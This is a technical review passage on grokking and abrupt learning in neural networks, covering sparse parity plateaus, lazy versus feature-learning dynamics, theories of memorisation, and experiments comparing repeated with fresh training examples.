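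In mathematical form, each input x_i is +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the k relevant inputs. With three relevant inputs,

y = x_a × x_b × x_c

where a, b and c are unknown but never change. Knowing one or two of the relevant inputs doesn't help at all, since the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. A learner that has found part of the answer therefore predicts no better than one that has found nothing, which makes a plateau likely.

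With 50 inputs, three of them relevant, there are 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible subsets. Identifying the right one takes about 14 bits of information, and each label provides at most one bit. In principle, few examples are needed. After 20 random ones, each wrong subset has a one in 2²⁰ chance of matching every label, so there is a 98% chance that only the right subset is left.

Gradient descent can't use the examples this efficiently, because it only receives averages over them. Theorists study such methods as statistical query algorithms, in which each query returns a slightly inaccurate average of some quantity over the data. Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so a query that would reveal one subset gives almost no information about the others, and the learner has to test a large share of them. The number of queries grows roughly as n^k, which is 125,000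 for this example.

When the number of inputs doubles from 50 to 100, the number of subsets rises about eightfold, to 161,700, but identifying one of them takes only three more bits. Theorists call this difference between the two requirements a gap between information and computation. The gap depends on the method. If the labels contain no errors, a computer can treat each example as an equation modulo 2 and solve the equations, which takes roughly 50 examples for 50 inputs. This method fails when some labels are wrong, and gradient descent does not use it.

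Edelman and colleagues express the limit as a trade between four resources. For gradient descent to find every possible parity with probability δ, it must satisfy

r × T / τ² > ½ × δ × (number of subsets)

where r is the number of parameters, T is the number of steps and τ is the size of the errors in the gradient. Reducing the errors to τ takes about 1/τ² examples. A larger network, more steps or more data can therefore each make up for a shortage of the others, and so can luck, since a researcher who accepts a low success rate needs less of everything.

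The bound is much too weak to predict how long a particular plateau will last. With 50 inputs, three of them relevant, the right-hand side is at most 9,800. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has over 50,000 parameters, so the bound does not rule out success in a single step. The bound is more useful for showing how the difficulty grows with n and k.

### Hidden progress during the plateau

Before this work, the same researchers and another colleague trained networks on sparse parity with fresh examples at every step. Several standard architectures learned the task with up to eight relevant inputs. The loss stayed almost flat and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew as n^O(k), meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This growth is close to the limit for statistical query algorithms.

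The researchers found that gradient descent makes steady progress using what they call a Fourier gap, a small difference between the average gradient on the relevant inputs and the average gradient on the others. It does not search blindly through the subsets, though a blind search would take a similar time and would also produce a plateau followed by a jump.

A calculation for one neuron shows how small this difference is. Suppose a neuron has 50 inputs with equal weights and is active when at least 26 of them are +1. The first gradient on each input weight is the average of the input times the label over all examples, counting examples where the neuron is inactive as zero. With three relevant inputs, the size of this average is about 0.00115 for each relevant input and about 0.00007 for each of the other 47. These numbers are Fourier coefficients of the neuron's pattern of activity, which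 explains the name.

The relevant inputs receive a push about 16 times as strong, but it can't be seen in a single example, which contributes −1, 0 or +1 to each average. The random error in the average falls to 0.00115 only after about 340,000 examples, or more than 10,000 steps with batches of 32. Because every batch is new, the errors largely cancel over these steps while the small pushes add up.

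The researchers also defined a progress measure, the largest distance any input weight has moved from its starting value. It rises during the plateau while the loss barely changes. Unlike restricted loss in modular addition, it can be computed without knowing the finished network's algorithm, or even which inputs are relevant.

### A plateau from one equation

The whole plateau can be calculated for a simplified network of a kind that the earlier single-pass work also analysed. The network has 48 inputs in three groups of 16, with one relevant input in each group. It computes a weighted sum for each group, and its output f(x) is the product of the three sums. It trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when the output has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1.

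While the outputs are small, the loss is simply 1 − y f(x). Multiplying out the three sums gives many terms, but any term that contains an irrelevant input averages to zero, because that input is +1 as often as −1. The only term left is the product of the three useful weights, so

average loss = 1 − w_a w_b w_c

Gradient descent increases each useful weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. On average it does not change the irrelevant weights at all. If the three useful weights start at the same positive value w, they stay equal, and

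dw/dt = w²

With k relevant inputs, each weight depends on k − 1 others, and the equation becomes dw/dt = w^(k−1). For k = 3, the solution is 1/w = 1/w₀ − t, where w₀ is the starting value. If w₀ is 0.01, then w = 1/(100 − t).

The table follows this solution, with all the irrelevant weights remaining at a size of 0.01:

| Time | Useful weights | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.999999 | 50.4% |
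| 50 | 0.02 | 0.999992 | 53% |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.999875 | 75% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 99% |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 100% |
| 99 | 1 | close to 0 | 100% |

The useful weights take 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 and only nine more to reach 1. The loss falls by a thousandth over those first 90 units, and nearly all of the remaining fall comes in the last few units. The useful weights grow throughout, so the progress measure would rise from the start.

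The plateau occurs because each useful weight grows slowly until the others are large. This does not involve memorisation, and neither do the attention equations of Zucchet and colleagues.

In this example, accuracy rises well before the loss falls, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the output. The loss, a continuous measure, drops more sharply than accuracy rises, which is the opposite of cases where all-or-nothing scoring makes smooth progress look sudden.

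The plateau lengthens sharply as the number of relevant inputs, k, increases. Growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 4.6 units of time when k is 2, 99 when k is 3 and 5,000 when k is 4.

Adding weight decay at a rate λ to this network changes the equation to dw/dt = w² − λw. With λ = 0.005, the useful weights take about 138 units to reach 1 instead of 99. If λ is greater than 0.01, decay outweighs growth from the start, so the weights shrink towards zero and the network never learns the parity. In grokking, by contrast, moderate weight decay usually makes generalisation happen sooner. The simplified network therefore suggests removing weight decay as a sharper version of the second measurement, because this would shorten a plateau of this kind but lengthen the delay in grokking.

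### How a fixed sample turns the plateau into grokking

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on sparse parity with only 1,000 examples, and the networks grokked. Each example had 40 inputs, three of which determined the label. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and were trained with a weight decay of 0.01. With batches of 32, they went through the whole training set about every 31 steps.

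The Fourier gap helps explain why the fixed sample matters so much. For a neuron with 40 equal weights, the average gradient on a relevant input is about 0.0016. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, the error in that average is typically about 0.021, or 13 times as large. These errors cancel over time with fresh data, but a fixed sample repeats them in every epoch, so training keeps pushing the weights towards patterns that exist only by chance in those 1,000 examples. The network can fit its training set by following these patterns, without finding the relevant inputs.

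Given this calculation, it seems surprising that the network ever generalises. Edelman and colleagues attribute its success on small samples mainly to its width (the number of hidden neurons). Each neuron starts with different random weights, and a few happen to put more weight on the relevant inputs. These neurons have a larger Fourier gap and need fewer examples.

Their theory is clearest for networks in which each neuron starts with only a few nonzero weights. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on two of 50 inputs, chosen at random. Three of the 1,225 possible pairs contain only relevant inputs, so about one neuron in 408 has a head start. A network of 10 neurons has about a 2% chance of containing such a neuron. A network of 1,000 has two or three on average, and one of 100,000 has about 245.

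#### Changing the number of examples and nothing else

Edelman and colleagues then made the third measurement by training about 200,000 networks on parities with 50 to 300 inputs, of which three or four were relevant. Some runs used fresh data throughout, and the others drew on a training pool of 100 to 1,000,000 examples. Every run used a batch size of 32 and had a limit of 100,000 steps, so a full run processed 3.2 million examples. That meant using each example 32,000 times in the smallest pool and about three times in the largest.

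For each combination of settings, they trained 50 networks and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less. The learning rate and weight decay were the same throughout. Three findings bear on the comparison between the two regimes:

- Networks could learn from samples far smaller than the number of examples processed, so repeats could take the place of much of the fresh data.
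- Near the smallest sample that allowed learning, networks grokked, and they needed many more steps than networks with more data.
- Wider networks succeeded at least as often at every sample size, apart from differences small enough to be chance, and they could learn from less data.

The second finding matches the narrow window of data in modular addition. It also shows that researchers can move between grokking and the single-pass plateau by changing only the size of the pool.

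In some narrow networks, success rose as the pool grew, then fell, and rose again when the pool was very large or the data were fresh. Wider networks did not show this pattern. The theory of a critical dataset size, in which more examples always favour the general rule, does not predict it. Edelman and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but they report that where these changes occur depends on the weight decay. Some of the failed runs may also have been on long plateaus that would have ended after step 100,000.

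Every network in the main experiment had the same weight decay, so these runs do not show the effect of removing it. The results include success and time to convergence, but not the loss on used and unused examples across the whole range of pool sizes. So no single experiment here combines all three measurements.

More recent work has reproduced the fixed-sample result but has not filled this gap. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer networks, with batches of 32 and weight decay, on parities of two, three and four relevant inputs out of 400, 100 and 50 respectively. With ordinary gradient descent, test error plateaued for a long time before the networks grokked. A modified optimiser largely avoided the plateau on the same tasks. The length of the delay therefore depends on both the dataset and how quickly the optimiser moves the weights in the useful directions.

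### Whether the same circuit forms

Even if training on fresh data and on repeated data produces similar jumps, the jumps could come from different circuits. The best evidence that grokking and ordinary learning produce the same circuit comes from networks that were all trained on repeated data.

Nanda and colleagues examined modular-addition networks trained on 40 to 90% of the table. Some had grokked and others had generalised immediately, but all used some version of the algorithm that adds angles. In both groups, waves at a few key frequencies explained 91 to 99% of the variation in the output, except in one network trained on 80% of the table, where they explained 64%.

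Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, made a more controlled comparison by changing only the size of the starting weights and keeping the training data, architecture and weight decay the same. Large starting weights led to grokking, and small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy catches up with little delay. In the modular addition experiments, which used 70% of the table, each neuron in both kinds of network responded mostly to a single frequency. On a scale where 1 means a single wave and 0.5 means an equal mixture of a sine and a cosine, the grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the others 0.53.

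They found the same agreement in a task from physics. The networks were given 300 images of a 16 × 16 grid, in which each square represents a tiny magnet pointing up or down, and had to classify each pattern as ordered or disordered. Both groups relied on the energy of the pattern, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets disagree. But Manning-Coe and colleagues found no counterpart here to the measures that showed progress before the jump in modular addition, and saw no sign that the network was developing before it generalised. Grokking may therefore not always involve hidden progress, or their measures may have missed it.

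The networks used the same features but differed in how much they could be compressed. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks could lose far more of their smallest weights than grokked ones and stay accurate, which made them up to five times as compressible by this measure. This advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. The representation by frequencies was also starting to break down in the most compressible networks, so they are not simply a more compact version of the same circuit.

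Neither comparison includes single-pass training, but for sparse parity there is separate evidence from each regime. Merrill and colleagues searched their grokked networks for the smallest group of neurons that gave the same predictions as the whole network. This group was large before the jump, but afterwards it contained only six or eight of the 1,000 neurons in all five runs. These neurons' weights were about as large as the others' until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly.

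The numbers six and eight suggest a kind of circuit that can compute the parity of the three relevant inputs with one neuron for each of their eight possible settings. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. A version with four exists too, but training did not produce it. Merrill and colleagues infer the circuit from the number of neurons, so their evidence is weaker than the detailed reconstruction of the algorithm for modular addition.

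Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on fresh data to compute the parity of five of its 50 inputs. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. This small network soon learned the task, while most groups of five neurons with new random weights did not. A few neurons with lucky starting weights were therefore enough to learn the task in single-pass training as well.

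Both experiments found that a small part of the network could perform the task, but they used different tasks, starting weights and methods of selecting neurons. They do not show that the same neurons, or the same circuit, would emerge in both regimes. A direct test would start two identical networks from the same random weights, train one on fresh examples and the other on a fixed sample, and compare the neurons that each ends up using. If both networks used the same neurons, the fixed sample would have changed mainly when the circuit came to determine the network's output. If they used different neurons, repeated data would also have changed what the network learned.

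## Whether memorisation is needed for delayed generalisation

Memorisation could be related to grokking in three ways. It could accompany grokking, with the network fitting its training examples before it generalises. It could delay generalisation, so that a network that did not memorise would generalise sooner. Or it could help cause generalisation by preparing the network for the solution it finds later.

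Memorisation accompanies grokking partly by definition, since a run counts as grokking only if training accuracy rises well before test accuracy. Whether memorisation only delays generalisation or helps to cause it is a question about mechanism. If researchers prevent memorisation, generalisation should come earlier if memorisation only delays it, and later or not at all if memorisation helps to cause it.

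### From nearly fixed features to learned ones

A network's hidden layers turn each input into a set of numbers, its features, and the output layer combines them. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the starting weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed list of features of x, and training only decides how much each one counts. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits its data in this way and only later learns better features.

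They chose a task that the starting features handle badly. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is y = ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction. The network has N hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

When ε is small, the starting features are mostly linear, so they help little in predicting a square. A lazy network needs examples in proportion to D² to learn this target, while a network that adapts its features needs them in proportion to D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. For training sets between these sizes, a lazy fit fails on new data but feature learning can succeed.

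The network never generalised when trained on 50 examples. It grokked with 120, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. In the grokking run, the network first fitted its training data with the linear part of its output, which raised the test loss because the target has no linear part. The test loss fell once the weights began to line up with β.

The output scale α controls how long the lazy stage lasts. Multiplying the output by 100 lets the network fit the same targets with weight changes about a hundredth as large, so the features change less. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay in that network, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 then restored it. Large starting weights also make a network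 lazy, which may be why earlier researchers linked grokking to weight size. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

The polynomial network was trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and its weights grew as it grokked. The weights of a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs also grew as it grokked. These results rule out circuit efficiency as a general explanation of grokking. Both networks were trained with squared error, however, so circuit efficiency could still explain grokking in networks trained with weight decay and cross-entropy.

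These experiments support the claim that early fitting delays generalisation, and count against the claim that early fitting helps cause it. When a small α removed the lazy stage, the network learned useful features straight away. But lazy training may not explain every case of grokking. The transformer still grokked although its loss soon departed from the linear approximation, and Kumar and colleagues call the shift from lazy training "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". The shift is sufficient only when the training set is of intermediate size.

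### A proof for large starting weights

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the shift can be sharp. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The starting weights are A times a fixed vector, with A large, and the weight decay λ is small but not zero. The shift then happens at about

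t = (ln A) / λ

For any number c between 0 and 1, the network at time (1 − c)(ln A)/λ classifies inputs as the best lazy classifier would, in the limit of large A. At some time between (ln A)/λ and (1 + c)(ln A)/λ, its weights come close to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin the network can achieve. The margin measures how clearly a network of a given weight norm separates its training examples. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the shift is short compared with the wait before it.

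The starting weights are A times a fixed vector. Weight decay at rate λ shrinks that factor to A e^(−λt) after time t, while the direction of the weights hardly changes. While the weights are large, they amplify small changes in direction, so a tiny change is enough to fit the data. At t = (ln A)/λ, the factor reaches 1 and the amplification is gone, so fitting the data requires a substantial change in direction. With A = 100 and λ = 0.001, this takes about 4,600 units of time, and halving λ doubles that time.

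In one example, the early solution is a lookup table. The network had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The theory predicts that a lazy network reproduces the entries it has seen, along with their mirror images, and fills in zero everywhere else. The training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps for these settings, within a factor of five of the observed delay.

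Another pair of experiments shows that fitting the training data first and generalising later do not always occur together. In the first, each input had 100,000 numbers, three of which determined the label. Early training favours solutions that spread their weight over many of these numbers, and would need on the order of 300,000 examples to generalise. Later training favours solutions that use few of them, so on the order of 100 examples is enough. The network grokked when trained on 256 examples.

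Lyu and colleagues then tested the opposite case, using 32 examples whose labels suited the network's preference early in training. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but with more training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, which they call misgrokking. Whether the early fit amounts to memorisation therefore depends on how well the early preference suits the task.

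The theorem requires smooth networks, which excludes some common ones, and the first-order conditions do not guarantee the best possible margin. It also requires weight decay. Networks learning modular addition without weight decay eventually generalised, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses two similar phases, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly among solutions that all fit the training data.

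### Grokking without a change of algorithm

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies a model that has no features to learn. A "student" learns from N examples to copy a "teacher" that computes a fixed weighted sum of d random inputs. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold.

A random sample varies more in some directions than in others. Along a direction with variance ν, the student's error shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The training loss weights each squared error by the variance in its direction, while the test loss weights all directions equally. Errors in low-variance directions therefore shrink slowly and add little to the training loss, but they count fully in the test loss.

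Let r = d/N be less than 1. Late in training, both losses fall at the rate 4η(1 − √r)², and the test loss is 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up that factor:

delay = ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With 1,000 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and a very strict threshold, the delay is about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples and about 41 steps for 10,000. The student's test accuracy jumps when its loss crosses the threshold, but the student itself doesn't change suddenly, so Levi and colleagues describe the jump as an artefact of how they measure accuracy.

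When there are more training examples than input dimensions, the student has too few weights to memorise arbitrary answers. Its training loss still becomes low before its test loss does, so it memorises if the word only describes performance. But it has no separate memorising solution that it later abandons, so memorisation does not explain the delay.

Grokking also occurs in other simple models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) presents a solvable model that groks without regularisation. In the model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), leftover weight on irrelevant features can keep test accuracy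 below its target even when the weight on the useful feature is nearly right.

These models show that a delay does not require a change of algorithm, though one can still occur in other networks. In modular addition, for example, Nanda and colleagues identified the new algorithm and tracked its formation during training.

### Escape from a trap

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, published in June 2026, Ibrahim Ersoy and Karoline Wiesner attribute the delay to a barrier the network must cross. Their linear network, described earlier, has three layers of weights, and its data contains two patterns, one slightly weaker than the other.

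The trap comes from a penalty on the squared weights. If s is how strongly the whole network has learned a pattern, the penalty on that pattern is proportional to s^(2/3), which rises very steeply near zero. Learning a little of the pattern therefore increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error, even when learning all of it would lower the total loss. A network that has not begun to learn the pattern remains stuck until random variation between batches pushes it over this barrier.

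Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately created the trapped state by training the network under a penalty too strong for it to keep the weaker pattern. They then lowered the penalty. With plentiful data, the network stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the missing pattern.

A gap between training and test error appeared in a run with only 25 training examples. After about 1,500 epochs, test error fell sharply to just above training error. So the gap can close late and abruptly even when the network never memorised the training examples.

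The experiment shows that such a trap is possible, but it doesn't show that networks ordinarily fall into one. The network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. The source of the noise in the 25-example run is unclear, because the stated batch size of 64 is larger than the training set.

In the runs with plentiful data, Ersoy and Wiesner tested whether noise drives the escape. Their theory predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in batch size divided by learning rate. Five learning rates at a single batch size fit this closely, with an R² of 0.991, but an escape time inversely proportional to the learning rate would still give an R² of about 0.91. Varying the batch size would be a better test.

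### The case that fitting must come first

Yuandong Tian argues in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* that early fitting is a necessary step. The theory covers a network with one hidden layer, which trains on a fixed set of examples with squared error. The hidden layer turns the inputs X into features F = σ(XW), where W is its weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The output layer, with weights V, turns the features into predictions FV. If Y holds the correct answers, then the hidden layer learns from the signal

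G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ

apart from a correction for averages. Training goes through three stages:

1. **Lazy learning.** V starts as small random numbers, so G is mostly noise. As V learns to predict the answers from random features, G begins to carry information about them.
2. **Independent feature learning.** G drives each hidden neuron to improve its own feature, separately from the others.
3. **Interactive feature learning.** Neurons with similar features push each other apart, and G concentrates on the features that are still missing.

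The central theorem describes the second stage. A neuron with weights w climbs the energy function

E(w) = ½ |Yᵀσ(Xw)|²

where Y now has its averages subtracted. This measures how strongly the neuron's feature is related to the answers. For addition modulo an odd number M, with a squared activation and the full table, every peak of this function is a wave with a single frequency. These are the same kind of features that Nanda and colleagues found.

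According to another theorem, a number of examples roughly proportional to M ln M is enough to preserve these peaks. As a share of the table, this number falls in proportion to (ln M)/M, or by a factor of about 2.8 between M = 113 and M = 401. Nanda and colleagues found a change in the same direction between those two table sizes. With too little data, the peaks can instead be features that fit only the training examples. Tian therefore distinguishes temporary memorisation, which is a fit to random features, from lasting memorisation, in which the features themselves have memorised the data.

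#### How much fitting the signal needs

In Tian's theory, G starts to carry information about the answers within the first few steps, long before the network fits its data, even though Tian writes that lazy learning "has to happen before feature learning". After a short time t, G is approximately t YYᵀF. Later it shrinks because the error Y − FV shrinks. Once the output layer fits the data as well as it can, what remains of G is roughly proportional to the weight decay. In an experiment on arithmetic modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

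The output layer has to learn something before the features can improve, but when it fits the data too well, it leaves little error for the hidden layer to learn from. This supports the claim that memorisation delays generalisation. The early fitting that helps cause generalisation only partly trains the output layer, which need not have memorised anything. Tian also allows for networks that learn features so early that training and test performance never separate. Starting the output weights at zero sped up feature learning.

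Even a partly trained output layer is not always necessary. In the polynomial experiment, Kumar and colleagues fixed the output weights at 1 and trained only the hidden layer, which still learned features. Because those output weights were not close to zero, the error reached the hidden layer from the first step. (Tian cites the same work as finding that a larger output scale speeds up grokking, but it found the reverse.)

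#### The same signal from fresh examples

A short calculation shows that the useful signal does not depend on repeated data. Take a network with one output, trained on a stream of fresh examples, and let f be the feature that one hidden neuron computes. If the output weights start at zero, the neuron's output weight after a short time t is about t E[y f], where E is the average over all possible examples. The neuron's own weights then move in the direction that increases

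½ (E[y f])²

This is Tian's energy function for one output, computed over the whole data source instead of a fixed sample. The output weight stores an average over the stream and does not record any particular example.

Abrupt learning on fresh data, as in sparse parity and the running-sum task, is therefore compatible with the early part of the theory, but it contradicts the stronger claim that a network must overfit before it can learn features. The theorems assume a fixed sample, so they do not settle the question. The theory also leaves out the time between stages, so it cannot predict how long a plateau lasts on either fixed or fresh data.

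### Which accounts could apply to single-pass training

When every batch is fresh, training and test accuracy agree, so there is no delay between them under any of these accounts. The accounts could still explain a plateau followed by a jump in both.

| Account | What takes time | With fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy training, then feature learning | the features change slowly | a plateau is possible |
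| Large starting weights and weight decay | the starting weights have to shrink | the proof does not carry over |
| Linear student and teacher | the sample varies little in some directions | the lag disappears as data accumulate |
| Noise-driven escape | the network has to cross a barrier | a plateau is possible after a trapped start |
| Tian's three stages | the hidden layer needs a useful signal | the early signal remains |

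Slow feature learning is the most promising explanation for a jump in single-pass training, since features can be slow to change whether or not examples repeat. But in the polynomial task, a lazy network can learn the target from its starting features once the stream has supplied well over D² examples. A lazy start can therefore explain a jump only if the features change before then.

Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the starting features can separate all the training examples. If they could do this for an endless stream of examples, the lazy solution would already generalise, so generalisation would not be delayed. The predicted time is also too long for the formal-language experiment of Lubana and colleagues. With their weight decay, the learning rate assumed earlier and starting weights scaled up tenfold, the shift would come after about 23 million steps, long after their runs had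 ended.

A barrier does not depend on a fixed sample, and Ersoy and Wiesner's runs with plentiful data show a plateau without a gap between training and test performance. However, their trap requires a penalty on the weights, and Gopalani and Hu saw plateaus without weight decay. Noise-driven escape might therefore contribute to some single-pass plateaus, but it cannot explain the ones Gopalani and Hu saw.

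### When the data change during training

A network that has trained on one dataset often generalises worse on a later one than a new network would. Researchers call this primacy bias. In *What can grokking teach us about learning under non-stationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2026) conjecture that a network replaces outdated features by the same process that replaces random features in grokking. If so, methods that speed up grokking should also help networks adapt to new data.

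Lyle and colleagues control the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes the network less. Their method keeps the weight norm roughly constant and temporarily raises the learning rate when they want the features to change.

They tested this on addition modulo 117 with 20% of the pairs, which the networks typically fitted within 1,000 steps. Some networks then continued at a learning rate too low for grokking, sometimes for several hundred thousand steps. The features changed and the networks generalised when the learning rate rose to 0.01, but not when it rose only to 0.001. A long period of memorisation therefore did not prevent later generalisation, and the delay depended on when the features began to change.

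Changing the features was not enough in some networks, because training also has to be able to reach a general solution. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, large updates no longer led to generalisation because the attention layer had become harder to train. Applying weight decay to the scale of the normalised signals solved this problem.

To study changing data, they trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then for another 70 on the whole collection. With both the constant norm and the raised learning rate, the final test accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network started with. In Atari games, where an agent's own behaviour changes the data it receives, the benefits varied between games, and high learning rates sometimes made training unstable.

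The image classifiers trained on the same photographs for up to 140 epochs, and the game-playing agents reused stored experience. No one has yet tested the conjecture on a changing data stream in which each example appears only once.

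## What repeating examples changes

On several tasks, a network with a fixed training budget learns a rule better from repeated examples than from fresh ones. Most of the explanations so far treat repetition as an obstacle, because it lets a network fit its training set before it develops the better features or more efficient circuit needed to generalise. If repetition had no other effect, fresh examples would work at least as well as repeated ones.

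### A task that networks learned only with repeats

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two whole numbers modulo 67. The numbers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, which gives a trillion possible pairs, enough to train without repeating any. Every model had the same training budget of 600 million examples, counting repeats, and only the data budget, the number of distinct examples, varied.

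| Distinct examples | Average uses of each | Models above 50% accuracy | Models at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 600, 120 or 60 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With unlimited data, the models always answered 0, the most common answer, which is right about 3% of the time. With 10 million examples or fewer, they overfitted. With amounts in between, accuracy rose in sudden steps separated by plateaus, the last two at about 51% and 99%. All seven successes were among the 25 models trained with repeats on 50 million examples. If 50 million examples were no better than an unlimited supply, this would happen by chance in only about one in 400 such experiments.

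None of the single-pass models had learned the task, even after 2 billion examples. With 100 million distinct examples, one of 19 models had reached 99% after a billion examples, and five had after 2 billion. The number of times each example is used seems to matter here. At the earliest checkpoints with a fully successful model, each example had appeared about 12 times in the 25-million set, 9 times in the 50-million set and 10 times in the 100-million set. These figures are rough because the checkpoints are far apart.

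The single-pass models also trained on repeated content. The answer depends only on the remainders of the two numbers after division by 67, and there are 4,489 pairs of remainders, so a single pass over 600 million examples covers each pair of remainders about 134,000 times. The successful models differed in that they trained on the exact same pairs of numbers more than once.

Repetition had a milder effect on a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the model predicts correctly. After about a billion training examples, models averaged 62 with 25 million distinct examples, 37 with 100 million and 27 with an unlimited supply. The best number of distinct examples grew with the length of training. After 30 million training examples, the models with 1 or 5 million distinct examples were ahead, but they overfitted and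 stopped improving at scores of 21 and about 38, respectively.

A third task was to compute eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space, for 10 × 10 matrices. In earlier single-pass work, transformers needed eight layers to learn this. Charton and Kempe trained models with four layers. None of the five models with unlimited data learned the task, but four of the 30 with smaller datasets reached 99% accuracy.

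### Mixing a few repeated examples into a fresh stream

Repetition can also help a network when most of its examples are new. In Charton and Kempe's two-set training, each example comes from a small fixed set with probability p, and otherwise from the rest of the data. If the small set has S examples and training uses T examples in total, counting repeats, each example in the small set appears pT/S times on average.

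Models learning the greatest common divisor drew each training example from a fixed set of 50,000 with probability 0.25, and otherwise from an unlimited supply. Over 600 million examples, each member of the small set appeared about 3,000 times, and the average score rose from 25 to 67. For multiplication modulo 67, 15 of 26 models reached 99% when the repeated set held 2.5 million examples and was sampled with the same probability. None of the 30 models trained only on fresh examples did.

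The choice of repeated examples made little difference. Charton and Kempe tried sets of easy examples, sets of rare ones and sets drawn from distributions known to help training, but on the whole these did no better than a random set. Regularly replacing the set did not help either. Mixing repeated examples with the others in each batch was essential. When each batch came entirely from one set or the other, the divisor score never rose above 15 and no model learned multiplication. Charton and Kempe leave open how a network benefits from an example repeated so rarely.

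### Why this is not grokking

Charton and Kempe list differences between their results and grokking. Their models show no delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Their datasets contain millions of examples instead of hundreds or thousands. Grokking also depends heavily on the optimiser, whereas the advantage of repetition on the divisor task held under four optimiser settings, including one with neither weight decay nor dropout.

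In a smaller experiment, ten models were trained to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices from 200,000 examples. After the models had seen each example about ten times, the test loss levelled off in all ten. In four models it then dropped again, and accuracy climbed above 95%. In the other six, the test loss began to rise while the training loss kept falling, and accuracy stayed near 2%. Unlike networks that grok, the six models that overfitted did not go on to generalise.

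The six failures might still be unfinished grokking runs, because training stopped after about 150 uses of each example, while the division run by Power and colleagues needed roughly 110,000. The four successes cannot be grokking, because they generalised before they overfitted.

### What limits a single pass

Theorists have found a setting in which they can prove that reusing data helps. Each input z is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve. The label depends only on x, the component of z along one hidden direction, and the network has to find that direction. A simple example is

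y = x³ − 3x

The overlap m measures how closely a neuron's weights align with the hidden direction, from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (perfect alignment). Random starting weights have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for d = 5,000.

How quickly the overlap grows depends on the target's information exponent, which is defined using the Hermite polynomials. The first four are x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. When x follows a standard normal distribution, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The information exponent is the position in this list of the first polynomial that correlates with the target. It is 3 for the example above, y = x³ − 3x. The average of xy is the average of x⁴ minus three times the average of x², or 3 − 3 = 0, so no linear function of x correlates with the label.

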